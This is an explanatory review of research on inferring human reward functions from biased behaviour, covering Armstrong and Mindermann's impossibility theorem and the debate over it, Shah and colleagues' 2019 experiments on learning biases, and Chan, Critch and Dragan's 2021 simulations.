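# Human irrationality and reward inference: research at and around the Center for Human-Compatible AI

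## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

Reward inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what the person does. A machine observes someone driving, cooking or picking the better of two answers, and searches for a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action to represent what the person wants. The standard methods are called inverse reinforcement learning because they reverse ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it.

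Inferring what people want from what they do is a main concern of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Most AI systems pursue an objective that their designers fixed in advance, and designers can easily choose the wrong one. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, blames social media feeds' fixed objective of maximising "engagement" for a drift towards extremes. The center proposes a machine that aims to help people realise the future they prefer, starts out uncertain what that future is, and treats human behaviour as evidence about it. Such a machine needs a model of how people's wants lead to their actions.

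The usual account is *Boltzmann rationality*, or noisy rationality. People choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)), with the sum running over all available actions a′

Here s is the person's situation, Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and 99% at β = 5. Economists call the same formula multinomial logit, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

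The formula allows only for random mistakes, but people also have *systematic biases*, which lead them to err repeatedly in the same direction. One such bias is *myopia*, giving too little weight to distant rewards or ignoring them. Suppose a student has an exam on Saturday. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality can treat one evening of television as noise, but if the student watches television every evening that week, the machine will infer that the student prefers television to passing.

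### Four explanations of one student

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot work out what a person wants from behaviour alone if it makes no assumption about how the person errs and must learn the errors too. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. It came from outside Berkeley. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sören Mindermann was a former intern there who had moved to the Vector Institute in Toronto. Berkeley researchers then built on the result, beginning in 2019, when Shah and colleagues tried to get around it by learning the person's bias from data.

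In the proof, a *policy* is a rule saying which action the person takes in each state. A *planner* p is the procedure by which the person turns a reward function R into a policy π, so p(R) = π. All of the person's irrationality is in p. A planner-reward pair is *compatible* when p(R) equals the policy that the machine observes.

Now take the student again, with five free evenings before the exam and a choice each evening between studying and television. The student always chooses television. Here are four pairs that produce exactly this policy:

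| Pair | Reward function | Planner | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 1 for passing, 0.1 for each evening of television | Picks the act with most reward tonight and ignores Saturday | Get the student to study |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Returns "television" whatever the reward function | Nothing, since all outcomes are equally good |
| Greedy | 1 for doing exactly what the student does in each state, 0 for anything else | Picks the act with the highest immediate reward | Keep the television on |
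| Anti-greedy | −1 for doing exactly what the student does in each state, 0 for anything else | Picks the act with the lowest immediate reward | Keep the student away from the television, exam or no exam |

Most people would choose the myopic pair without much thought. By that student's own standards, watching television is a mistake, because five evenings of it are worth 0.5 and passing is worth 1. Each of the other three pairs predicts the student's behaviour perfectly, although Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate and they do look like cheating.

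Their Theorem 1 generalises the trick to any policy and any reward function by showing that some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns the policy whatever reward function it is given. This planner therefore returns the observed policy for the chosen reward function, which is all that compatibility requires. The theorem's second half is that any planner able to produce the policy does so for some reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions and only a few planners. The student's five evenings of television are compatible with wanting to pass, wanting to fail, or wanting something unrelated.

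Watching the student for longer would not show the machine what the student wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes that the machine already knows the student's complete policy, which covers what the student would do in every state, including states that never come up. The machine can already predict every action perfectly, so it would learn nothing from observing more of them.

This sets the result apart from the ambiguities that researchers in the field already knew. Doubling every reward, or adding 1 to all of them, doesn't change the person's preferences, so that ambiguity is harmless. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a less harmless ambiguity, which arises even when the person is noisily optimal. Suppose each state has a number, which is added to the person's reward (suitably discounted) when they enter the state and subtracted when they leave.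 The differences in value between plans stay the same, and so does the person's behaviour, but the reward function may look quite different. Observing the person in environments that work differently can resolve this kind of ambiguity. It does not necessarily resolve the ambiguity about planners, because an indifferent planner can contain a list of what the student does in each environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect the theorem to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without adding a premise. Here the "is" is the student's behaviour, and the "ought" is what would be good for the student, in the student's own terms. The premise needed to get from one to the other concerns the planner.

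### What a wrong guess can cost

A machine that acts on the wrong reward function may do badly, and the paper gives a bound on how badly. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between the best achievable score and the score that the policy gets: Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R). For every policy π that the machine might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the machine does, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible choice under some reward function that fits everything it has observed.

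Comparing a reward function with its negative shows where the half comes from. Suppose the best plan for the week scores 5, the worst scores −5, and the machine's plan scores 2, a loss of 3. If every sign is flipped, the machine's plan scores −2 and the best plan scores 5, a loss of 7. The two losses add up to 10 for any plan, so at least one of them is always 5 or more. The machine can hedge by aiming for a score of 0, but then it loses 5 in both cases.

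The bound comes from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues on machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. One NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* thought this part added little to the earlier theorem, and advised the two researchers to focus on the part about simplicity. That seems right. A theorem that allows any planner cannot rule out any reward, and the obvious remedy is to restrict which planners are allowed.

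### The simplicity argument

Occam's razor is the rule of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not rule out the indifferent student, even though that student's planner looks contrived. The rule does make learning possible despite most theorems of this kind.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Suppose the program for the simplest compatible pair is a million bits long. With an added instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, the program outputs the policy. With a further instruction to build a planner that always returns this policy and attach a reward of zero, it outputs the indifferent pair. For the greedy pair, the further instruction is instead to assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and build a planner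 that picks the act with the highest reward. Adding two minus signs then gives the anti-greedy pair. If these additions take at most 200 bits, the shortest program for any degenerate pair is at most 200 bits longer than the one for the simplest pair.

Explaining the student as indifferent is therefore less contrived than it looks. Any explanation has to generate the student's behaviour, and a degenerate pair needs only a line or two more than the shortest way of doing that.

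The argument holds for what Armstrong and Mindermann call a "reasonable" programming language, one in which additions like these lengthen any program by at most a small number of bits, c. They need this condition because complexity depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" encodes the myopic student and every other pair needs a program as long as a book. Defining a reasonable language is an old open problem, and they leave the required size of c to intuition.

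They also prove that, in reasonable languages, a planner p paired with a reward R is about as complex as the opposite pair, −p with −R. The planner −p does with R what p does with −R, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. In the student's case, the opposite pair describes someone who wants to fail, mildly dislikes television, and each evening picks whatever brings the least reward. This student also watches television every evening, and the description differs from that of the myopic student by two minus signs. Yet a machine should help with the exam under one pair and sabotage it under the other.

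Neither proposition shows that the razor would lead the machine to choose the wrong pair. That conclusion also requires the intended pair, the one people would endorse, to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove. They cannot do much better, because a proof would need a formal definition of the intended pair, and finding one would come close to solving the whole problem.

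Their case for the conjecture starts from how detailed human biases are. "Ignores Saturday" oversimplifies the student's bias. A faithful account would state how steeply the student discounts an exam four days away, and whether the student discounts a concert in the same way. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An intended pair has to include all such details. No one can simply read them off the policy, because people disagree about what counts as a bias. American and Indian respondents explain the same behaviour in different ways, and some participants in a study by Slovic and Tversky changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The intended pair therefore also contains information about whoever judges what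 counts as a bias. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

The NeurIPS reviewer who had objected to the bound also criticized this step. The submitted draft included it in a theorem as a formal assumption, which the reviewer called strong and unjustified. The authors' explanation in their reply convinced the reviewer, who raised the score. The final paper states the step as a conjecture.

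Changing the measure of simplicity helps less than one would hope. A machine could count a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy, so this would not penalise it. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, and limiting only the planner's still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as one that treats a student as indifferent from Monday to Wednesday and greedy on Thursday and Friday.

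### Does the argument prove too much?

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the same reasoning would also rule out Occam's razor in physics, where nearly everyone trusts it. In his analogy, the laws of nature correspond to the planner and the initial conditions of the universe to the reward function, and together they produce everything that happens. Degenerate pairs exist here as well. In one, the initial conditions are empty and the only law is that these events occur. In another, the initial conditions already contain all the events and the laws do nothing. By the construction above, such pairs are barely more complex than the simplest one. The true laws are also complicated, and physicists haven't finished finding them, but few philosophers of science would give up the razor for reasons like these.

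Kokotajlo's other objection was narrower but more serious. Everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove is consistent with the intended pair being the simplest of all. If the shortest program for the student's behaviour uses a myopic planner and a wish to pass, then each degenerate pair contains that program and is slightly longer. For their argument to work, the intended pair must be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour, not just complex, and nobody has shown that it is.

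Some people who replied disputed the analogy with physics. They said that physicists mostly want to predict events, and any pair that fits is enough for that. Predicting the student is no harder in principle, but a difficulty arises when a machine needs the reward function by itself, in order to maximise it. Kokotajlo answered that physicists need the split as well, to say what would have happened if things had gone differently. Under the law "these events occur", posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. One commenter conceded that simplicity alone might fail in physics too, but argued that physics may really follow a simple law that holds whatever the starting point, whereas it would be astonishing if people had a reward function in their heads that drove what they do. Armstrong argued similarly that describing someone as a planner plus a reward function is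 a stance the observer adopts. A physicist with unlimited data and reasoning power could reach a complete answer, he said, while someone studying human preferences with the same advantages would still have decisions to make.

On the narrower point, Armstrong argued that the intended pair takes more information to specify than the degenerate pairs. The indifferent and greedy students never make a mistake, and the anti-greedy student makes the largest possible mistake every evening, so degenerate pairs contain almost no information about bias. The intended pair implies a detailed pattern of mistakes across almost every state, and a program for it must be long enough to produce that pattern as well as the behaviour. Kokotajlo replied that Armstrong was assuming his conclusion, because if the intended pair generates the behaviour in the first place, the program produces the pattern of mistakes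 without having to be any longer. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but pointed out that nobody has found a simple way to get from the behaviour to the pattern of mistakes.

Kokotajlo seems to be right that the conjecture is open, and that past failure to find a simple recipe is weak evidence for it. But this doesn't affect the theorem or either proposition, and the conjecture matters less than the exchange suggests. Even if the intended pair is the simplest, it is simpler than its negation by at most two minus signs, and a slightly different programming language could reverse the order. In physics, a double negation in the laws is harmless because the predictions stay the same. Here, the sign of the reward function decides whether the machine helps the student or works against the student, and a margin that depends on the choice of language is a poor basis for deciding that. Kokotajlo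 also suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient, because a mature science of the mind will probably explain behaviour by many components that don't divide neatly into planner and reward, and people will have to argue over which of them a machine should serve and which it should improve upon.

### Normative assumptions

The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people judge every day what others want and when they are acting irrationally, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not learned by observing behaviour, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*.

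Full rationality is one such assumption, but it is too strong. A machine that uses it can show people manipulative advertisements, observe that they buy the products, and conclude that they really like them. Boltzmann rationality is a weaker assumption, but it cannot account for a student who is myopic every evening. Assuming only simplicity is too weak. The two researchers hope to find a small set of assumptions between these extremes, with the rest learned from data.

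One possible way to find out what a person wants is to examine the algorithm that produces their behaviour. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and calculate from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who could see her algorithm could tell them apart, since one version computes the odds from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. But this works only if the parts of the algorithm are labelled correctly, and a brain has no labels, so the observer has to assume something about what its parts represent.

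Normative assumptions can be much shorter than what they uncover. Armstrong later sketched a program that scans an agent's code for a component that scores histories and another that picks actions by those scores, then reports the scores as the reward function. It would succeed on many artificial agents more complicated than itself, but find nothing in a human brain. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong restates the whole problem in terms of information. Biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, and normative assumptions have to supply the difference. Armstrong suggests that for a machine that already understands human concepts, an instruction to treat a body of psychology research as roughly true might supply most of the assumptions needed.

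Work from 2026 on identification, the question of when data determine a unique answer, shows what can be inferred under such assumptions. Rawat and Rust show that a noisily optimal person's reward can be identified if we know how their actions change their situation, how far they discount the future, and the reward of one action in every state. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can also identify the reward, with an added error if the model of the person is wrong. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that actions alone cannot distinguish a user who misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate from an unbiased user in a different environment. It also shows that a machine can expose confirmation bias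 by forcing a run of failures, because the biased user gives the bad news too little weight and keeps choosing the failing option.

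## Learning the bias from data: Shah and colleagues, 2019

Any assumption about how people err may be wrong, and a machine that relies on a wrong one will misread what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student shows what psychologists call the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. A machine that assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards may conclude that the student enjoys long nights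 of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

Researchers had already written particular biases into their models. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who eats at a doughnut shop on two outings out of three and at a vegetarian café on the other. Their model, which allows for temptation, gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the café, while a model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. But this approach requires researchers to know which bias to include, and nobody has a complete list of human biases. Shah and colleagues therefore asked whether a neural network could learn the person's planner from data.

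### What replaces the missing information

Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that a person's biases and reward function cannot both be inferred from behaviour without assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks, so they use one neural network to model the person's planning in all of them. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so this one is less likely to learn a planner that merely lists what the person does in each task. Even so, a reward function and its negative can still fit the behaviour equally well.

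Shah and colleagues try two ways of determining the sign of the reward. Algorithm 1 assumes that the person's rewards are known for some of the tasks. Algorithm 2 uses no known rewards and instead assumes that the person is close to optimal.

Rohin Shah discussed both in a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, and called the version with known rewards unrealistic. Filan thought that experimenters could sometimes make the rewards known by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so anyone who maximises expected utility values them exactly twice as much as one.

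### Finding a reward by working backwards through a planner

Both algorithms need a planner that a computer can adjust in small steps. Shah and colleagues start from *value iteration*, a standard procedure for finding the best action in every state. It begins by giving each state a value of 0 and then repeats one update:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · Vₙ(s′)], with the sum running over all next states s′

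P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, R is the reward for that move, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor below 1. Suppose a corridor ends in a square that gives a reward of 10 on arrival, and γ is 0.9. After one round, the neighbouring square has a value of 10. After two rounds, the square behind it has a value of 9, and after three, the square behind that has a value of 8.1. Value spreads by one square per round, so an agent five squares away has no reason to move towards the reward until the fifth round.

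A *value iteration network* performs these rounds as layers of a neural network. On a grid, a move leads only to nearby squares, so the network can compute the sum with a convolution, the operation that image-recognition networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. Another layer picks the best action. The network learns the numbers in the convolution from data, so it can also learn an inaccurate model of where moves lead.

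Because the network is differentiable, a computer can calculate how a slight change to any number in it would change the policy it produces. Gradient descent uses this to reduce the mismatch with the demonstrator's policy. It can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until the network plans as the demonstrator does, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards. In the second case, if the demonstrator turns left where the network would turn right, gradient descent raises the guessed rewards on the left or lowers those on the right, and continues until the two policies agree as closely as possible.

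Algorithm 1 trains the network on the tasks with known rewards, freezes it, and searches for the rewards in the remaining tasks. Algorithm 2 simulates optimal agents with random rewards and trains the network to imitate them. It then uses the network to make an initial guess at the demonstrator's rewards, and adjusts the network and the rewards together. Starting from an optimal planner is meant to keep the learned planner close to optimal. Filan objected that how close it stays depends on incidental settings such as training time, and suggested penalizing movement away from the optimal planner. Shah agreed that a penalty would be easier to control, and said that starting from an optimal planner was the first approach that came to mind.

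### Twelve simulated demonstrators

The demonstrators were programs moving around random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that had a positive or negative reward. The programs sometimes slipped sideways when they moved. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, and Shah and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs. Algorithm 1 received the rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 received none of the rewards, but trained on an additional 7,000 simulated optimal policies.

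One demonstrator planned optimally and five had a bias. Two of the biased demonstrators used *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55. If both offers are pushed back 30 days, they count as 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the day comes. A *naive* discounter doesn't foresee this change of mind, so it heads for a large reward along a route that passes a small one and stops at the small one. A *sophisticated* discounter foresees the change and takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

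The *overconfident* demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping and walked close to penalties, while the *underconfident* one overestimated it and made wide detours. The *myopic* one planned only a few steps ahead, so distant rewards did not affect its choices. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to its own biased values.

Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally with the rewards it inferred and measuring how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network on either optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents, then used it to infer rewards without learning the demonstrator's bias. The table shows average scores separately for demonstrators with and without noise. It also includes an exact planner, which runs a smoothed form of value iteration instead of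 a trained network.

| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2, adjusting planner and rewards in turn | 84.2% | 85.8% | 85.0% |
| Algorithm 2, adjusting both together | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
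| Exact planner, no learning of bias | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the planner beats both fixed assumptions, but most of the advantage comes from handling noise rather than bias. For the six demonstrators without noise, five of whom are biased, assuming optimality works as well as Algorithm 1. Shah and colleagues suspect that this is because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, and going there earns most of the reward.

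Someone who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and picked the matching assumption, would average 85.7%. Algorithm 1 averages 3.8 points more, and almost all of that improvement comes from two of the twelve demonstrators, the noisy hyperbolic discounters. It scores 98.5% and 98.8% on them, while the Boltzmann assumption scores 77.3% and 74.5%. Learning a bias can therefore help a great deal, but in this experiment it did so only for those two demonstrators.

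Shah had expected known rewards to give Algorithm 1 a much larger lead over Algorithm 2. Shah and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to Algorithm 2's assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal, which was true of most of the simulated demonstrators.

### Did the network's errors outweigh the benefit?

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Their evidence comes from the optimal demonstrator without noise, where the exact planner earns 98.1% of the reward, Algorithm 1 earns 86.9%, and the two versions of Algorithm 2 earn 86.2% and 88.5%, a loss of roughly 11 points. Algorithm 1 gains an average of 9.8 points over the Boltzmann assumption and 22.5 over assuming optimality, so "dwarfed" is too strong even if the loss is 11 points in every case.

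The exact planner assumes an optimal person, and the demonstrator in this test is optimal, so the results don't hold everywhere. With a noisy version of the same demonstrator, the exact planner earns 8.7%, almost the same as the 8.5% for the network that assumes optimality. Better planning doesn't correct for a wrong assumption about noise, and over all twelve demonstrators the exact planner falls well behind both algorithms.

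Shah and colleagues did not test an exact planner that assumed Boltzmann rationality, which might have beaten everything in the table. Shah told Filan that it would do better than the network version. They also made no comparison with perfect models of each bias, which Chan, Critch and Dragan did in 2021.

The network also made errors because it had only ten layers of planning. Value could spread only ten squares, while a walk between opposite corners of the grid takes at least 26 moves. Later networks are much deeper. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) solved nearly all of their 100-by-100 mazes, while the original design solved well under 40%. But they trained on shortest paths, not on the routes of biased walkers.

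Inferring the reward may be easier without modelling the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer the reward function directly from a demonstrator's policy, using examples where both were known. On Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the network came close to the maximum and matched or beat Algorithm 1 for all twelve demonstrators. Schwarzer and colleagues conjecture that Algorithm 1 loses accuracy because it first approximates the planner and then inverts the approximation. If so, the 2019 results are better evidence about one method of learning biases than about whether biases can be learned from data.

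The direct method still needs known rewards, and people must behave the same way when it is used as they did in training. Within those limits, it can handle behaviour that no planner would produce. In a simulated pick-and-place task, Schwarzer and colleagues gave the method only gestures towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

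### Accurate predictions and a useless reward

Shah and colleagues also ran Algorithm 2 without first training the network to be optimal, which removes the assumption that determines the sign of the rewards. Planning with the inferred rewards then earned 2.6% of the maximum reward when the planner and rewards were adjusted together, and −3.9% when they were adjusted in turn. A randomly chosen reward function would also earn about zero, because positive and negative rewards were about equally common.

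Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards, and checked how often each planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's next action. For the optimal demonstrator, joint training from a random start was right 72% of the time, against 60–64% for the other networks. The exact planner was right only 26% of the time, although its rewards earned 98.1%. Ties between equally good actions lower all these figures, but they don't explain why joint training from a random start predicted best with almost the worst rewards.

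Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains how a machine can become very good at predicting someone while learning nothing about what that person wants. Training rewards the network only for matching behaviour, so this failure can't be detected from its prediction score.

### From gridworlds to people

Shah and colleagues used simulated demonstrators instead of humans in the 2019 study. This let them check the inferred rewards against the true ones, but it also guaranteed that each demonstrator had the same bias in every task. They call the assumption of a constant bias very strong, since people probably use different shortcuts for different kinds of task. Filan added that many human biases are mistaken beliefs about the current situation, whereas the simulated demonstrators always had an accurate map.

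By 2020 Shah mostly agreed with Filan that Boltzmann rationality is a reasonable default, even though it handles systematic mistakes poorly. Shah was also "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence. Shah thought a helpful system would mostly read, ask questions and check its plans with people, and that inferring goals from demonstrations would be much less than a fifth of its work.

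Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground, in which researchers specify the general form of a bias and learn the details from data. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) did this for human movement in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*. Their model attributes a person's errors to uncertain perception, imprecise movement, prior beliefs and what the person is trying to avoid. They fitted it to individuals in three experiments.

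Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who consider only some of the surrounding objects when they plan. One simulated driver tends to overlook ice. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward for driving on ice from this driver's route, and still reproduces the route badly. Banerjee and colleagues' method recovered the attentional biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes, from about 12 minutes of driving each. They gave the method the true reward function, and they name tests on human behaviour as an important next step.

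Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used data from real people, 52 of whom crossed a simulated road and 47 of whom overtook on a simulated highway. Their model contains several planners that share one reward function but plan different distances ahead, and it learns which to rely on in each situation. On episodes kept out of training, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. A version that kept the mix of planners fixed throughout each episode predicted 61.7% and 67.5%, so letting foresight vary from moment to moment accounts for part of the gain.

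Better prediction does not establish that the inferred rewards are closer to what the participants wanted, as the 2019 runs without a sensible starting point showed. Copying the participants without using a reward function predicted their actions even better, at 68.9% and 79.4%. The rewards that Kim and colleagues inferred also resembled the standard method's, with average correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two runs of the same method agreed about as closely, so the more realistic planner had a much clearer effect on the predictions than on the inferred rewards.

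## What a right or wrong model of bias is worth: Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021

Shah and colleagues gained little from learning biases, and they partly blamed their neural network. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) left the network out and gave the machine a model of a person's bias, first a perfect one to measure the possible gain, then a wrong one to measure the possible loss. When the model was right, some biased people revealed more about what they wanted than a perfectly rational person did. A machine with the wrong model could do worse than if it had ignored the person altogether.

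### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman update, the step that value iteration repeats. For each action available in a state, the update computes the average of r + γV (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state), then sets the state's value to the highest of these averages.

A rational person uses the true probabilities P, the true rewards r and a discount factor γ close to 1, and takes the best action in every state. Changing one part of the update gives the person one bias, and a single number sets how strong that bias is.

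| Bias | Change to the update | Effect of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average of the actions' values, weighted by exp(β × value), replaces the maximum | β = 0 gives random choices, and a large β approaches rationality |
| Illusion of control | Pⁿ replaces P, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1 | Above n = 1, the person is too sure of the likeliest outcome |
| Optimism or pessimism | Each probability grows by a factor of exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescaling | Positive ω gives an optimist, negative ω a pessimist |
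| Loss aversion ("prospect bias") | A gain of r counts as log(1 + r), a loss of r as −c · log(1 + r) | A larger c makes losses loom larger |
| Extremal | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV replaces r + γV | Near α = 1, the person seeks the single best moment |
| Myopic discounting | A smaller γ | At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts |
| Myopic planning | The person stops after h rounds | At h = 1, only the immediate reward counts |
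| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V)/(1 + kV) replaces r + γV | A larger k makes the person more impatient |

Suppose a person walking on ice steps the intended way 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. This person expects to go the intended way 97% of the time if n = 2, and 38% of the time if n = 0.1.

Like Shah and colleagues, Chan and colleagues simulated people so that they could check the inferred rewards against the true ones. If an experimenter instead asked volunteers what they want, the experimenter would have to make assumptions about how biases affect the answers. An experimenter also cannot choose which biases a volunteer has, and most people have several.

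### How a biased person can reveal more

A machine can learn what a person wants from their behaviour only if they would have behaved differently with different wants, and a rational person often wouldn't have. If someone always eats at the best restaurant in town, the machine can't tell whether it is the best by a little or by a lot. It can if they sometimes eat elsewhere by mistake, because such mistakes are more frequent when the margin is small.

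To measure the difference, Chan and colleagues use *log loss*, which is −log of the probability that the machine gives to the true reward function. If four reward functions are equally likely at the start, the log loss is log 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It falls to 0 when the machine is certain of the right one. The *mutual information* between reward and behaviour is the average fall in log loss for a machine with a correct model of the person:

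I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ))

Here θ is the reward, d(θ) is the policy the person's planner produces from it, and H is the average uncertainty, before and after the machine sees the policy. No inference method can gain more than this on average.

Proposition 2 in the paper compares a rational person with a Boltzmann-rational one. Suppose one action gives a reward of θ, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the other gives 0. The rational person always takes the first action, so the machine learns nothing about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time when θ is 1, 2, 3 or 4, respectively. These percentages all differ, so a machine given the percentage can identify θ, which provides all 1.39 nats of information about it. The argument works for any number of values, so the difference in how much the machine learns from the two people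 has no upper limit.

However, the machine must see the whole policy, meaning the exact percentages, but in practice it sees only individual choices. By a calculation that is not in the paper, one choice in this example gives only about 0.05 nats of information on average. Telling θ = 3 from θ = 4 with odds of 20 to 1 would take roughly 200 choices. The machine must also know β, because someone who takes the first action 88% of the time could have θ = 2 and β = 1, or θ = 4 and β = 0.5.

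Chan and colleagues argue that learning θ can matter in a new environment, even though the first action is always best in this one. Suppose the person is later offered a gamble that yields θ with probability 2/7 and −1 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if θ is 3 or 4 but not if it is 1 or 2, and nobody could tell which is the case from watching the rational person.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, found a similar contrast for people who are still learning what they like. If a machine can assume only that a person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best but not by how much. It can learn the value of every action, up to a constant, if the person's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern with a known β.

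Boltzmann noise is not a systematic bias, though. For other errors, Chan and colleagues prove only that an irrational planner can exist whose behaviour fully reveals its reward function in a setting where a rational planner's behaviour reveals nothing about it. The planner in that proof follows a different policy for each reward function, and they call it contrived. The evidence that realistic biases help with reward inference therefore comes from simulations.

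### Three sets of simulations

The first set used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The machine observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference, so approximation caused none of the errors. Given enough data, every bias in the table except loss aversion led to better reward inference than rational behaviour did, at some strength of the bias. With 30 steps, optimism at ω = 3.16 did best, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise at β = 10.

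This result is weaker than it sounds because Chan and colleagues compared each bias at its best strength, and many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. Even at their best strengths, five of the seven other biases did worse than Boltzmann noise, which the standard model already allows for. Also, n = 0.1 describes a person who thinks all possible outcomes are almost equally likely, which is the reverse of an illusion of control.

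The second setting was a five-by-five grid of slippery ice, with holes that carried a penalty of 10 and two reward squares worth between 0 and 4 each. The results were similar, and the paths show why. Suppose the farther square is worth 4 and the nearer one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person takes a detour around a hole towards the farther square in both cases. A myopic person who plans five steps ahead goes to the nearer square if it is worth 1, which reveals whether that square has any value. Elsewhere on the grid, a rational person steps away from a hole whichever square is worth more, while an optimist risks the hole and heads for the better square.

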